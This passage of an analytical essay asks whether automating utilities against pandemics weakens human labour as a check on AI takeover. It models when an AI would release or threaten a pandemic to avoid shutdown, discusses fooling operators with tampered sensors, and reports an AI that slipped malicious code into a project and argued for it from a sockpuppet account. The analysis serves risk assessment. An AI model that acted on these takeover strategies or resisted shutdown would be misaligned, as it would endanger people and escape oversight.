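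A programme limited to farms, food factories and waterworks would therefore do very little for an AI that wanted to outlive humanity. It would help a human ruler more, because water workers could no longer threaten the ruler by walking out. So the automation that looks best for limiting the risk of AI takeover may not be best for limiting human misuse. There is little reason to think a planner could avoid both problems by choosing the right sector, because automating electricity helps both the ruler and the AI.

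Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, added that the supply chain for chips and energy is hard to separate from the rest of the economy. A mine or a railway may serve thousands of industries. This makes self-sufficiency harder for an AI, because it would depend on so many ordinary things continuing to work. It also makes it harder for a pandemic planner to say that a particular piece of automation has nothing to do with AI. Driverless trucks that deliver food, for example, could also carry other goods.

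Some parts of the AI production chain are easier to identify. Ticong (2026) reports in *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* that Built Robotics' machines are helping to build solar power for Meta's Hyperion data centre. A pandemic programme has no obvious reason to pay for a solar farm that supplies only a data centre. Withholding pandemic money would not stop such projects, though, because Meta has its own reasons to build them.

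Services that share no pipes or wires can still share software. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that electricity, water and communications can fail together because one failure causes the next, or because they all use a component with the same weakness. A government that automated its utilities quickly might well buy one control system for them all. An AI that had learned to exploit a flaw in the waterworks' software could then exploit the same flaw in the power station's.

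### Moving the operator off the site

Remote operation appears to change the least, because the same people still make the same decisions from home. Utilities can also adopt it faster than other kinds of automation in an outbreak. But it changes what those people can know and how easily someone else could replace them.

An operator at a plant can hear a pump grinding, take a water sample and turn a valve by hand. At home, the same operator has only sensor readings and a network connection, and the plant's controller cannot distinguish the operator's commands from those sent by a program or by an intruder with the operator's password. Good security makes commands from intruders or programs less likely, but the plant now depends on that security in a way it did not when the operator turned the valve by hand.

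False readings are a particular problem for the labour check. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an attacker could remotely tamper with a water plant's sensor data so that the plant failed to detect a dangerous mixture. A conscientious operator would refuse to send poisoned water to a town, but would have no reason to refuse if the screen showed that the water was fine. Somebody at the plant with a test kit might catch the problem, which is one practical reason for a daily visit, even at a plant that can run for a week without one.

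Remote working also makes operators easier to replace with software. An AI would need a robot to replace someone who works by hand, but it could replace someone who works through a screen if it had access to the same screen. A utility that was short of staff might grant that access itself. The change could happen overnight, in the middle of an outbreak, with no new equipment for anyone to notice. A hostile AI could then control the plant until something broke, but it would still need people or robots to make the repair.

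How much leverage remote operators have depends on what happens to the plant when they all refuse to log in. If a person has to approve each change, the plant will soon drift out of its safe range and shut down, so the strike will have much the same effect as a walkout. If the plant normally runs by itself and people intervene only when something goes wrong, it will keep running for hours or weeks, and the strikers will have given up their oversight without stopping the service.

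Gatik's system is closer to the kind that runs by itself, since its trucks need a human decision only in very unusual cases. One supervisor also watches several trucks, each of which would once have had a driver, so a person who wanted to misuse the fleet would have to persuade fewer people. But a remote supervisor can stop a moving truck, which a striking driver cannot do. Once a truck has stopped, somebody at the scene can also climb in and switch off the automated driving with a red emergency-stop button in the cab.

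Remote operation is therefore a poor guide to how much human control remains. A remotely run dam keeps most of the check that human labour provides if the software can only suggest changes and a person must confirm each one. Much less of that check remains at a remotely run power station where one tired engineer watches forty alarms, although both sites would count as having a human operator.

### When people need the machines

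Automation can also reverse the dependence, so that people rely on the machines. A town that has relied on an automatic water plant for ten years may have nobody left who can run it by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues expect something similar across whole economies. In their account, companies adopt AI to keep up with competitors, then need more AI to manage operations that have become too fast and complicated for people. Eventually people lose the skills to take over, and switching the systems off would take away their livelihoods. They compare this to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without enormous harm.

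A rough calculation shows why this matters for control. Suppose officials suspect that the AI running their region's water supply has turned hostile. Let $L$ be the number of deaths it would cause if it had, $C$ the number of deaths from switching it off, and $p$ the probability that they are right. If switching it off would prevent all the harm, they should do so when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose a hostile AI running a town's water supply would kill 100,000 people. If a trained crew could take over by hand, and the disruption would kill 100, officials should switch the AI off once they think there is a 0.1% chance that it is hostile. If there is no crew, and losing water would kill 10,000, they should wait until they think the chance is at least 10%. So if an AI behaved slightly oddly, officials might switch it off in a town with a crew but leave it running in a town without one.

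An automated system adopted as a precaution against a pandemic would be hardest to switch off during one. People sheltering at home need running water more than usual, and any crew that took over from the system would risk infection. Officials would probably also have less time to investigate. An AI or a coup leader might choose to act at that time.

Switching off one machine may not be enough. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to, which may continue on other computers or through people who have already acted on its instructions. To intervene, officials have to find the source of the trouble, see what it is doing, have the authority to stop it, and be able to isolate it while essential services continue. This is fairly easy with an old-fashioned chlorine controller, which is a single box on a wall. Most of it would be hard with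 a single AI service that schedules repairs, power and deliveries for a whole region.

Spare capacity can make an AI easier or harder to shut down. A separate manual system makes it easier, because people still get their water. But Sienicki and Sienicki warn that extra copies of the dangerous process itself make it harder to interrupt. The imaginary plant got through three months because it had a second copy of every part. If one of those parts were the AI controller, the backup would take over as soon as somebody shut down the original.

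Hendrycks and colleagues may be too pessimistic about how permanent this dependence is. Engineers do shut off parts of the power grid, their own example, when supplies run short, and hospitals cope because they have generators. Dependence becomes dangerous when people have no substitute, and a utility can prevent that if it keeps paying for one. But a substitute looks wasteful in every year without an emergency. A utility that bought robots partly because it could not hire enough operators would also struggle to keep a full crew trained in case it wanted to stop using the robots.

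The kind of automation also matters. A town that depends on a fixed dosing program is vulnerable to breakdowns, but the program cannot make threats. If the town depends on an AI, or on machines that a distant official can command, that AI or official can threaten to stop the water. The crew used to have the same power, but most of its members had to drink the same water as everyone else, so stopping it would have hurt them too.

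## How close is infrastructure that needs no people, and would pandemic spending bring it nearer?

A town can already buy an automatic chlorine doser, but no company sells a robot that can do everything a repair crew does. In their 2026 interview, Cotra and Lee argued about when machines will be able to do that work and all the other physical work that AI depends on. AI would then be self-sufficient, meaning it could keep running if every human died.

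In a January 2026 post, Cotra wrote that infrastructure that needs no people is more likely than not within ten years and might arrive within five. She added that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AI left behind could probably keep going for centuries. Lee puts the chance of such infrastructure within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Nobody has measured how many people today's AI needs (Cotra's guess is tens of millions), so both forecasts rest on judgement about the technology.

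### Hands, repairs and the last 1%

Lee doubts that robots have good enough hands. Humanoid robots can dance, but they struggle to pick up fragile objects, which takes exactly the right force. Rodney Brooks, a veteran roboticist, points out that the skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and argues that today's humanoids will not become dexterous without a comparable sense of touch. Cotra suspects that robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do.

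People with damaged hands offer some support for Cotra. Someone with numb fingertips is clumsier but can still pick up a full glass, and people who have lost an arm farm and weld with a split hook, two rigid fingers worked by a cable. They manage because they can watch what they are doing and find another way to do it. Robots have also improved quickly. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson posted a set of manipulation tasks that he thought were beyond current machines, and within a few months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with simple grippers. Lee himself accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, though perhaps only after existing machines had been fitted with bigger knobs.

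Lee is more convincing about reliability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and a cut finger heals by itself. Six years before the interview, Lee saw Starship's wheeled lunch-delivery robots working well and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects that maintenance and thin profits held them back. He expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or more affordable humanoids that are easy to repair.

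That is closer to Cotra's forecast than it sounds. Companies will probably ship about 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If shipments doubled every year after that, the total shipped would pass 100 million in 2036, about when she expects self-sufficient AI. But this requires ten doublings in a row, and today's robots must be good enough to count as the start of the trend, which Lee denies. If each robot lasted two years, about a quarter of the 100 million would have worn out by then.

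Lee expects people to keep a small part of most jobs even when robots work well, because a specialised machine that does 90% of a task is usually cheaper and more durable than a humanoid. He will therefore take it as an early sign that he is wrong if the number of humanoids rises sharply, even if they aren't very good. Cotra would count any automation of the AI production chain as progress, whatever the machine looks like, although she agrees that the last few jobs may need general-purpose robots or something more exotic.

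The exotic route would use tiny self-copying devices, partly biological, instead of robots. An extremely intelligent AI might direct people and machines in a laboratory to make them. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Engineers can build aeroplanes that outperform birds in some ways, he says, but are nowhere near building a bird. Pandemic spending would hardly affect this route, because no water utility would buy such devices. If an AI did succeed, it would no longer need power-station crews, even if a government had kept them in their jobs.

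### The robots of 2026

Most robots now working in industry are fixed machines that do one job. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed 59% of the new ones. The federation expects annual installations to grow about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. That growth is far too slow for Cotra's forecast, so her forecast depends on newer kinds of machine.

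The International Federation of Robotics (2026) also reports an average of 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, or about 66 workers per robot. Even South Korea, which has the highest ratio, has about nine workers per robot. Outside the factory, companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for moving goods.

Humanoids are much rarer and their numbers are growing much faster, though analysts disagree about how many there are. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 shipped (Fortune, 2026), Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a higher figure, and IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000. Counts for the first half of 2026 differ even more. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 worldwide,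 while Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports more than twice as many for China alone. The Chinese count comes from an industry body, which has some reason to prefer a large number.

Counterpoint Research's (2026) estimate is in between, at 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The firm expects more than 50,000 for all of 2026. It had counted more than 38,000 by the end of September, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), so the forecast looks about right.

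By Lee's own test, this growth suggests he may be wrong, but most of the robots don't do the kind of work he had in mind. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, research or producing training data, and another 19% to serving and guiding the public. Another 13% went to factories and 5% to warehouses, or about 4,000 robots. Much of the growth in the third quarter came from shops, theme parks and other public places.

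*Embodied AI*, a report by the German China-research institute MERICS, quotes the founder of the robot maker UBTech as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". MERICS found that most were in small trials and that they struggled to assemble cables and insert small parts, tasks a repair robot would have to do constantly. Many of the impressive videos show robots that are pre-programmed or controlled remotely by a person.

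### Chip factories and power stations

Lee doubts that chip-makers would gain much by replacing their staff. He argues that if workers aren't what limits output, robots would only save some wages. SK hynix, a South Korean memory-chip maker, seems to disagree, because it plans an autonomous factory by 2030. Its head of digital transformation, Doh Seung-yong, said that demand for AI chips was growing faster than manufacturers could expand, so the company also had to get more out of its existing factories, according to The Korea Times (2026). TrendForce's *AI Agents Enter Chipmaking* reports that SK hynix is testing AI agents on production lines in Cheongju and expects to finish by the end of the year. Samsung also wants factories without people by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*.

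These targets may slip, because somebody still has to maintain the machines. Dextro, a mobile robot arm made by Lam Research, services etching machines and installs some parts more than twice as accurately as a person working by hand. But DIGITIMES reported in December 2024 that a technician or engineer operates it. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, calls automated maintenance a foundational step towards autonomous factories and says the remaining challenge is getting equipment, robots and software to work together. If SEMI is right, chip workers' unwritten knowledge is a smaller obstacle than Lee supposes, although a trade association is likely to be optimistic.

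Saleem's *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* presents Samsung's plan as a way to escape its workers' bargaining power after a costly dispute over bonuses. Samsung also has ordinary reasons to automate, such as producing fewer faulty chips, so it is hard to know how much the dispute mattered. But a company that has just given in to its union has a commercial motive to remove the labour check, even without a pandemic or hostile AI.

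Power stations have automated control much further than repair. A gas-fired station in Shanghai can start up, connect to the grid, adjust its output and shut down without human intervention, according to Chinese state media (CGTN, *China commissions first smart unmanned control system*, 2025). None of these tasks involves repairing equipment. China Yangtze Power uses three specialised robots at its hydropower stations, including one that inspects and maintains equipment under water, according to Modern Power Systems. Each robot has its own set of tasks and presumably leaves the rest to people, which is the pattern Lee predicts.

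### What it would take to automate physical production

Another way to judge the distance is to ask what work would be needed in an economy that made only robots, chips and whatever goes into them. Such an economy is the starting point for an "industrial explosion", in which automated factories build more automated factories at an increasing rate. Combining US statistics on what industries buy from one another with a government database of the tasks in each occupation gives a rough estimate of that work. It excludes waiters, teachers and lawyers, and most of what remains is in construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industry.

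| Kind of task | Rough share of the work | What could replace the person |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork, planning and coordination, plus tasks the new economy could drop | 53% | Software, or nothing |
| Driving vehicles and operating machines | 6% | Sensors and software on the machine |
| Inspecting and measuring | 8% | Fixed instruments and drones |
| Manual work in factories | 17% | Robot arms, simple grippers and wheeled carriers |
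| Manual work outdoors, such as construction | 11% | Heavy machines with arms and interchangeable tools |
| Manual maintenance, repair and installation | 6% | General-purpose robots, probably |

The sorting relies heavily on judgement, and the shares are rounded. But if AI could do any job that a person can do through a screen, it could do more than half of this work without a physical body.

Such an AI could also make existing machines, such as robot arms, useful for many more jobs by planning their motions and recognising when something had gone wrong. Factories have mostly used these arms to repeat fixed motions, because engineers have to plan everything in advance, which often costs several times as much as the arm.

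Repair is harder to automate because every breakdown is a little different and the robot has to reach it through equipment built for human hands. Cables bend in ways that are hard to predict, and technicians can find some bolts only by touch. Even with a very capable AI in charge, today's hardware might be unable to do a few per cent of all the work. Engineers could reduce that share by designing equipment for robots from the start. In data centres, technicians already replace many failed parts by swapping plug-in modules. If the parts of pumps and switchgear were as easy to swap, a robot with crude grippers could do many of the repairs.

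If machines can do all but a few per cent of the work, a company that wants to build factories quickly can hire people for the rest and have an AI talk them through it, but the same gap would be a major obstacle for an AI with no people left. If the AI production chain employed 30 million people (an invented number, in line with Cotra's guess), 3% of the work would be 900,000 jobs. An industrial explosion could therefore be well under way while AI was still far from self-sufficient.

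### What pandemic money would add

Neither Mulhall and colleagues' priorities nor the four-pillars plan includes an automation budget to compare with commercial spending. The International Federation of Robotics puts the market value of industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent well over $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres. Public funding for robots is also substantial. MERICS describes Chinese state funds that will put about €120 billion into robotics and other new technologies over twenty years, or €6 billion a year.

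Suppose a government spent €1 billion on humanoids for use in a pandemic, which is less than half a per cent of what the four technology companies spent. It could buy between 16,000 and 28,000 robots at the average price MERICS gives for an industrial humanoid in China, €36,000 to €62,500. That is about two to three times the roughly 9,000 humanoids that factories and warehouses will receive in 2026 if they keep taking the share that Counterpoint found.

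The effect on timing would still be modest. Robots tend to get cheaper as their makers gain experience, so one can ask how much sooner the programme would bring the industry to a given cumulative output. If makers have already built $N$ robots, that total doubles every $T$ months, and the programme adds $B$ more, the gain is about

$$T \log_2\left(1 + \frac{B}{N}\right).$$

By the end of 2026, makers will have built roughly 70,000 humanoids. If that total doubles every twelve months, a government order for an extra 20,000 would bring progress forward by a little over four months. If the government waited until makers had built a million, the same order would bring it forward by about ten days. Both estimates assume that makers can build the extra robots on top of their other orders. If their factories are already full, the programme will mostly divert robots from other buyers, such as theme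 parks.

A small programme could matter more because it might automate jobs that companies find unprofitable to automate. For example, suppose a power station has automated all but three of its jobs (the numbers are invented). The three workers cost $240,000 a year and the machinery to replace them would cost $5 million. The owner keeps the workers because the machinery would take more than twenty years to pay for itself. A pandemic planner might well pay for it anyway, because the deaths of those three people could black out a city. A pandemic programme might therefore automate the last 1% that Lee expects companies to leave to people.

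It might also decide not to replace the three workers, because protecting them would cost far less. The risk comes from a programme that aims to remove people from the plant, when the city needs the plant to keep running.

Governments can also speed up automation by changing rules, which costs them almost nothing. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked, partly because the industry is not highly regulated, but power and water companies are. If a regulator waived the daily visit to unattended plants during an outbreak, every owner in its area could skip the visits at once, and the waiver might outlast the outbreak. In 2020 the US government let Medicare, its health insurance for older people, pay for many more appointments by video and phone, and Congress kept extending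 the change after the emergency ended in 2023.

A good design can spread just as widely. If a pandemic programme paid engineers to develop a pump or circuit breaker that a simple robot could swap out, and let anyone use the design, data centres and chip factories could adopt it too. SEMI's emphasis on interoperability suggests that common standards may be harder to obtain than robots. Power companies also keep equipment for decades, so even an excellent design would take a long time to reach most of the grid.

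COVID-19 is a weak test of whether a pandemic can change the pace of automation. Factories installed just under 400,000 industrial robots in 2020 and more than 500,000 in each of the next four years, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). This fits the IMF's finding that robot adoption rose after earlier outbreaks, though some of the early jump was probably a backlog of delayed orders. Installations peaked in 2022 and were still 2% below that peak in 2024, according to Daily Guardian's *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade*. Strong growth returned only in 2025, when few employers were still worried about infection. The pandemic may have brought some purchases forward by a year or two, but the totals show little sign of a lasting acceleration.

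In the AI production chain, firms' own motives for automating will probably outweigh anything a pandemic programme could add. No outbreak prompted SK hynix to start planning a factory that runs itself. Cotra also points out that if part of the chain is slow to automate, AI companies can try to take it over themselves.

If Cotra's forecast is right, self-sufficient AI is fairly close, but companies are moving towards it so quickly that a public programme might change the date by only a few months. If Lee is right, companies will leave the last jobs to people for decades, so a programme that automated those jobs anyway could make a much larger difference, but only once robots could do the work.

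The dangerous case lies between the two forecasts, where robots can do nearly everything but the owners of power stations and data centres still employ a few people because replacing them is not worth the money. A government preparing for a pandemic could then pay to replace the last workers an AI needs.

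## Would pandemic-proof infrastructure make a pandemic a better or a worse weapon for an AI?

An AI that still needs technicians has a strong reason not to start a pandemic, because the disease might kill them. Infrastructure that could run without technicians would remove that reason. But if the same infrastructure kept supplying food, water and power during an outbreak, more people would survive, and an AI would have less to gain by attacking them.

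### A weapon that leaves the machines standing

Diseases feature in many accounts of AI catastrophe because they kill people and leave machines intact. A nuclear war would also wreck power stations and chip factories, so an AI that won might have little left to run on. A disease also spreads by itself, so starting an outbreak doesn't require an army. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggests that killing most humans might be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict with them.

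An AI might not have to release the disease. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, pointed out in 2025 that a rogue AI could threaten people with a pandemic to stop them from shutting it down. He was interviewing Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy and whose team came up with the four-pillars plan. The threat would be more believable if the AI could survive carrying it out.

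RAND's researchers began with the hypothesis that AI is not a conclusive threat to human survival in any scenario. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that they considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle they saw was reaching isolated survivors, which an AI would have to do while its own infrastructure was failing.

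The RAND report, in passages quoted by The Sociable, also raises the possibility of humanity dying out even after an attack that left enough people to recover. If society had collapsed, the survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. Working farms, waterworks and power stations would reduce that danger, whether or not they also helped the AI.

Snyder-Beattie is fairly optimistic about defence. He accepts that an attack can cost a thousand times less than a vaccine stockpile, and that if an attacker and a defender could both act on one person in a sealed box, the attacker would probably win. But people are spread out. If ten people were in ten connected boxes and the attacker infected the first, the defender might lose that person but could wall off the other nine. Those nine would still need food and water, which pandemic-proof infrastructure would provide.

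### What happens to the workers

An AI could also attack while it still depended on people, if it made sure that some of them survived. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a 2025 story that Clymer calls his worst nightmare and not a prediction, describes such an attack. Humans still outnumber robots by about a million to one when the AI releases its pandemic. The AI has already protected chosen recruits and stocked hidden industrial bases, where it watches everything they do as they work. Clymer calls the weapon an "equalizer" because it brings humanity's physical power down closer to the AI's.

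The surviving armies fight back and at first seem to be winning. But their equipment wears out, and they can't find experts to repair or replace it. By January 2027 only 3% of humanity is alive. The AI's soldiers round up survivors, industry recovers under the AI's direction, and by 2031 robots outnumber human labourers. The AI then no longer needs people, though it chooses to keep some alive.

In a comment on the post, a reader objected that 3% of humanity could not maintain the industry an AI needs. That is about 240 million people, several times the tens of millions that Cotra guesses today's AI depends on, so there would be enough people in total but too few specialists. If the disease killed skilled and unskilled people at the same rate, only 3% of chip engineers would survive, and many of them would be starving or far from a factory. Clymer's AI deals with this shortage by starting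 again with simple technology and building up from there over several years.

The missing repair experts are probably the most useful detail in the story for a pandemic planner, because their absence hurts the humans. A country whose factories and power stations needed few workers could keep fighting for longer if it still controlled the machines. In Clymer's story it might lose that control, since the AI has already broken into data centres and military communications.

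The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also thinks an AI could use people instead of robots. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that an AI which killed almost everyone would need an independent industrial base, run either by robots or by loyal or enslaved humans. Without one, it might "decay into ruin". He was unsure how many robots people would destroy once they suspected an AI, or how much force the AI would need to deal with the survivors.

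*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) makes clear that human attackers may also need workers or robots to keep things running afterwards. The paper defines omnicide as killing all or almost all humans, and sorts AI-related cases by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI. A case that fits several categories goes in the earliest one on the list. Each category has an illustrative story, and in four of the five, machines take over much human work before the mass deaths begin.

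- Where nobody intends to kill, robots come to do almost all the work, farmland gives way to infrastructure for machines, and people starve.
- Robots make states more self-sufficient, so they trade less and treat one another as expendable. Automated border defences then escalate into a world war.
- A robotics company whose machines can supply all its needs is at war with governments. It releases a pathogen and offers its private vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the bargaining fails.
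- An AI that already rules the surviving humans quietly builds a robot economy, and exterminates people once it no longer needs them to run anything.

The exception is the story about individuals, who want everyone dead and have no plans for afterwards. Critch and Tsimerman wrote the stories to show that omnicide is possible, so the pattern isn't evidence of how likely omnicide is, but it does suggest that the labour check is relevant to states and companies as well as to AI. The company in the third story can risk killing the world's workers because it has robots to replace them and a vaccine for its own staff.

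### Dependence and denial

An AI that depends on human labour might hold back from starting a pandemic because a successful attack would ruin the AI. Automating the AI production chain weakens this deterrence by dependence. The AI might also hold back because the attack would probably fail. Snyder-Beattie uses the military term "deterrence by denial" for this and suggests that preparing for outbreaks could make biological weapons less appealing to future AI systems.

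Keeping services running adds to denial. People with food, water and clean air can stay isolated for longer, so more of them are alive when a vaccine or treatment arrives. They can also work out who attacked them and respond, for example by cutting the power to a data centre. Snyder-Beattie describes an even worse kind of outbreak, in which everyone would need medicine every day for the rest of their lives. Losing a power station or a drug factory would then kill people who had survived until then.

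Whether a project strengthens one kind of deterrence at the expense of the other depends mostly on which service it automates. Automated farms and waterworks mostly add to deterrence by denial, while an automated power supply also makes an AI less dependent on human labour.

If respirators keep grid operators alive through an outbreak, an AI that depends on those operators for electricity would risk less by attacking. But operators who knew that an AI had started the outbreak could refuse to supply the AI with power. If the AI had hidden its role, they would probably keep the grid running as a public duty, and the AI would benefit from their work without having to recruit them. Finding out quickly where a pandemic came from could therefore matter for deterrence as well as for public health.

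### Putting numbers on the attack

A small model shows how dependence and denial interact. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose an AI compares attacking with doing nothing, which it values at zero, and that it cares about its own survival. Let:

- $k$ be the chance that the attack succeeds, meaning that people can no longer resist
- $s$ be the chance that the AI's infrastructure then survives
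- $G$ be the AI's gain if it does survive
- $L$ be its loss if the attack succeeds but the infrastructure fails
- $R$ be the cost of a failed attack, after which people might find the AI and shut it down.

The value of attacking is

$$k[sG-(1-s)L]-(1-k)R.$$

The part in square brackets is the average value of a successful attack, allowing for the chance that the AI's own power fails afterwards. The formula multiplies this value by the chance of success, then subtracts the loss from a failed attack multiplied by the chance of failure.

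Let $G$ and $L$ both be 100 and $R$ be 50. The first case is an AI that depends heavily on workers, so $s$ is only 0.1, and an attack with an even chance of success. A success would be worth $0.1 \times 100 - 0.9 \times 100 = -80$, because the AI would probably die along with its victims. Half of that is −40. The even chance of failure subtracts another 25. The total is −65, so the AI does not attack.

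If companies and governments automate the AI production chain and $s$ rises to 0.9, a success is worth +80. Half of that is 40, and subtracting 25 for the chance of failure leaves +15. The AI now attacks, even though the attack is no more likely to succeed than before.

Finally, suppose that people are much better protected and still have food and water, so that $k$ falls to 0.1. The AI's expected gain is a tenth of 80, or 8, and its expected loss is nine-tenths of 50, or 45. The net result is −37, so the AI again does nothing.

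| | Attack succeeds half the time | Attack succeeds one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| AI would probably fail without people | −65 | −53 |
| AI would probably survive without people | +15 | −37 |

Protecting people seems to make an attack slightly less bad for a dependent AI (the −53), because the AI loses more if the attack succeeds than if it fails. Doing nothing is still better, so the decision doesn't change.

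With these values for $G$ and $R$, automation can never make an attack worthwhile if the attack's chance of success is below a third. Even an AI that was certain to survive would expect to lose more from failure than it gained from success. If people were well enough protected, the labour check would not be needed to deter this kind of AI from this attack.

If people are less well protected, the effect of further automation depends heavily on how much has already happened. When the attack has an even chance of success, the AI attacks once $s$ is above 0.75. A programme that raised $s$ from 0.1 to 0.2 would change the value of attacking from −65 to −55, and the AI still wouldn't attack. Raising $s$ from 0.7 to 0.8 would change the value from −5 to +5, and the AI would attack. So replacing the last few workers an AI needs could be far more dangerous than replacing the first few thousand.

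Nobody knows the real values of these quantities. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Estimates of $k$ and $s$ are parts of that larger guess. The model is more useful for finding which assumptions change the answer.

### When doing nothing is also a bad option

One such assumption is that an AI can safely do nothing. Greenblatt suggests it might prefer to act early because rival AIs with different goals might overtake it, because people might improve their safeguards, or because it might be impatient. But he also thinks the most plausible route to takeover may be for the AI to wait while people build everything it needs. In that case, its dependence on human workers would only delay the attack until there were enough robots.

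Suppose instead that people are about to shut the AI down, and that it considers this exactly as bad as a failed attack, which it values at −50. Failing would then leave it no worse off than not attacking, so it gains from attacking whenever it values success above −50, however small the chance of success.

An AI that depended on workers would still hold back, because a successful attack would be worth −80 to it. An AI that could survive without them would attack even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. Denial would not deter it, because it would have nothing to lose by failing. Protective equipment would still save lives in an attack but would not prevent one.

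This is probably the best argument for keeping the labour check even if people become well protected against disease. It depends on the AI thinking that dying with humanity is worse than being shut down, perhaps because other AI systems might pursue some of its aims if industry survived. An AI that saw no difference between the two would have no reason to hold back.

### AI that doesn't plan to survive

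The model also assumes an AI that plans for its future, which today's training may not produce. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that AI systems increasingly learn a general tendency to seek a high apparent score on whatever task they have, sometimes by cheating. As he understood one case, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing an AI on a hacking exercise when it tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. When the project's maintainer objected, the AI created a second account to argue that the code was harmless.

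A system like that may care about the next hour but not about whether the power grid is running next year, so its dependence on technicians would not deter it from starting a pandemic. But it would have no reason to start one unless doing so improved its score. Greenblatt thinks score-seeking could still lead to a takeover once AI systems can run the whole economy. The danger therefore remains, but it is much harder to describe with a formula about gains and losses from survival.

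### People who want everyone dead

For a human attacker who wants to kill everyone, the survival of the infrastructure is beside the point. Critch and Tsimerman suggest several motives, including punishing humanity for past wrongs, ending suffering, making a fresh start for AI, and showing off power. Such a person would count any complete success as a gain, so the value of attacking becomes

$$kG-(1-k)R.$$

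With the same invented numbers, the value is +25 when the attack has a 50% chance of success and −35 when it has a 10% chance. Automation has no deterrent to remove here, and anything that keeps people alive helps. Someone with these aims might attack despite a poor chance of success, but would still kill fewer people.

States and companies usually want to survive, so the risk of the disease spreading to their own people should discourage them from pursuing pandemic weapons. Snyder-Beattie calls this a strong argument, but points out that the Soviet Union still invested heavily in a very contagious virus. He thinks weapons programmes develop bureaucratic interests of their own and lose touch with what would be useful in a war. The Soviet Union never used the virus in a war, so the example shows only that the risk to itself didn't stop it from preparing such a weapon. Deterring an AI through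 its dependence on human labour relies on the AI being more rational about its own survival than the Soviet Union was.

There is some experimental evidence on the separate question of whether AI makes human attackers more capable. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They gave everyone ordinary internet access, and gave half of them leading AI models as well, with the safety filters switched off. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on laboratory tasks chosen to represent skills relevant to producing a virus.

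Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

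Hong and colleagues warn against treating this as a worst case. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, and people have become better at using them. However, the trial was easier than a real attempt in other respects, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. The trial is fair evidence that AI help did not turn novices into competent virologists in the summer of 2025, but weak evidence about what an expert could do with AI at the end of 2026.

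The trial is also evidence about whether an AI could get skilled work out of untrained people, as it would need to if a pandemic killed the specialists. Clymer's AI directs its laboratory staff through earbuds, much like the earpiece workforce that Cotra and Lee discussed. The low completion rates give some support to Lee's view that instructions are a poor substitute for experience. However, experts had expected one task to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, but it was fairly easy, and 55% of the internet group and 69% of the group with AI managed it. The participants decided for themselves when to ask for help, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. An AI that could watch every movement and correct mistakes as they happened might do considerably better.

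### Outbreaks that nobody planned

Most pandemics have no attacker to deter, so in a natural outbreak or a laboratory accident, infrastructure that keeps running just saves lives. Vermeer wrote that none of RAND's AI extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but an accidental pandemic could still kill enormous numbers of people without coming close to causing extinction.

An AI that depended on workers would have its own reasons to worry about such an outbreak, which would give it a motive to keep them alive but also to stop depending on them. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about an AI with its own intent to kill, the trouble starts when a social media AI realises that a disaster might kill the humans who supply its electricity. Instead of helping to protect them, it decides to acquire more abilities so that it can deal with such threats itself.

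## How can the two risks be weighed, and can one design serve both?

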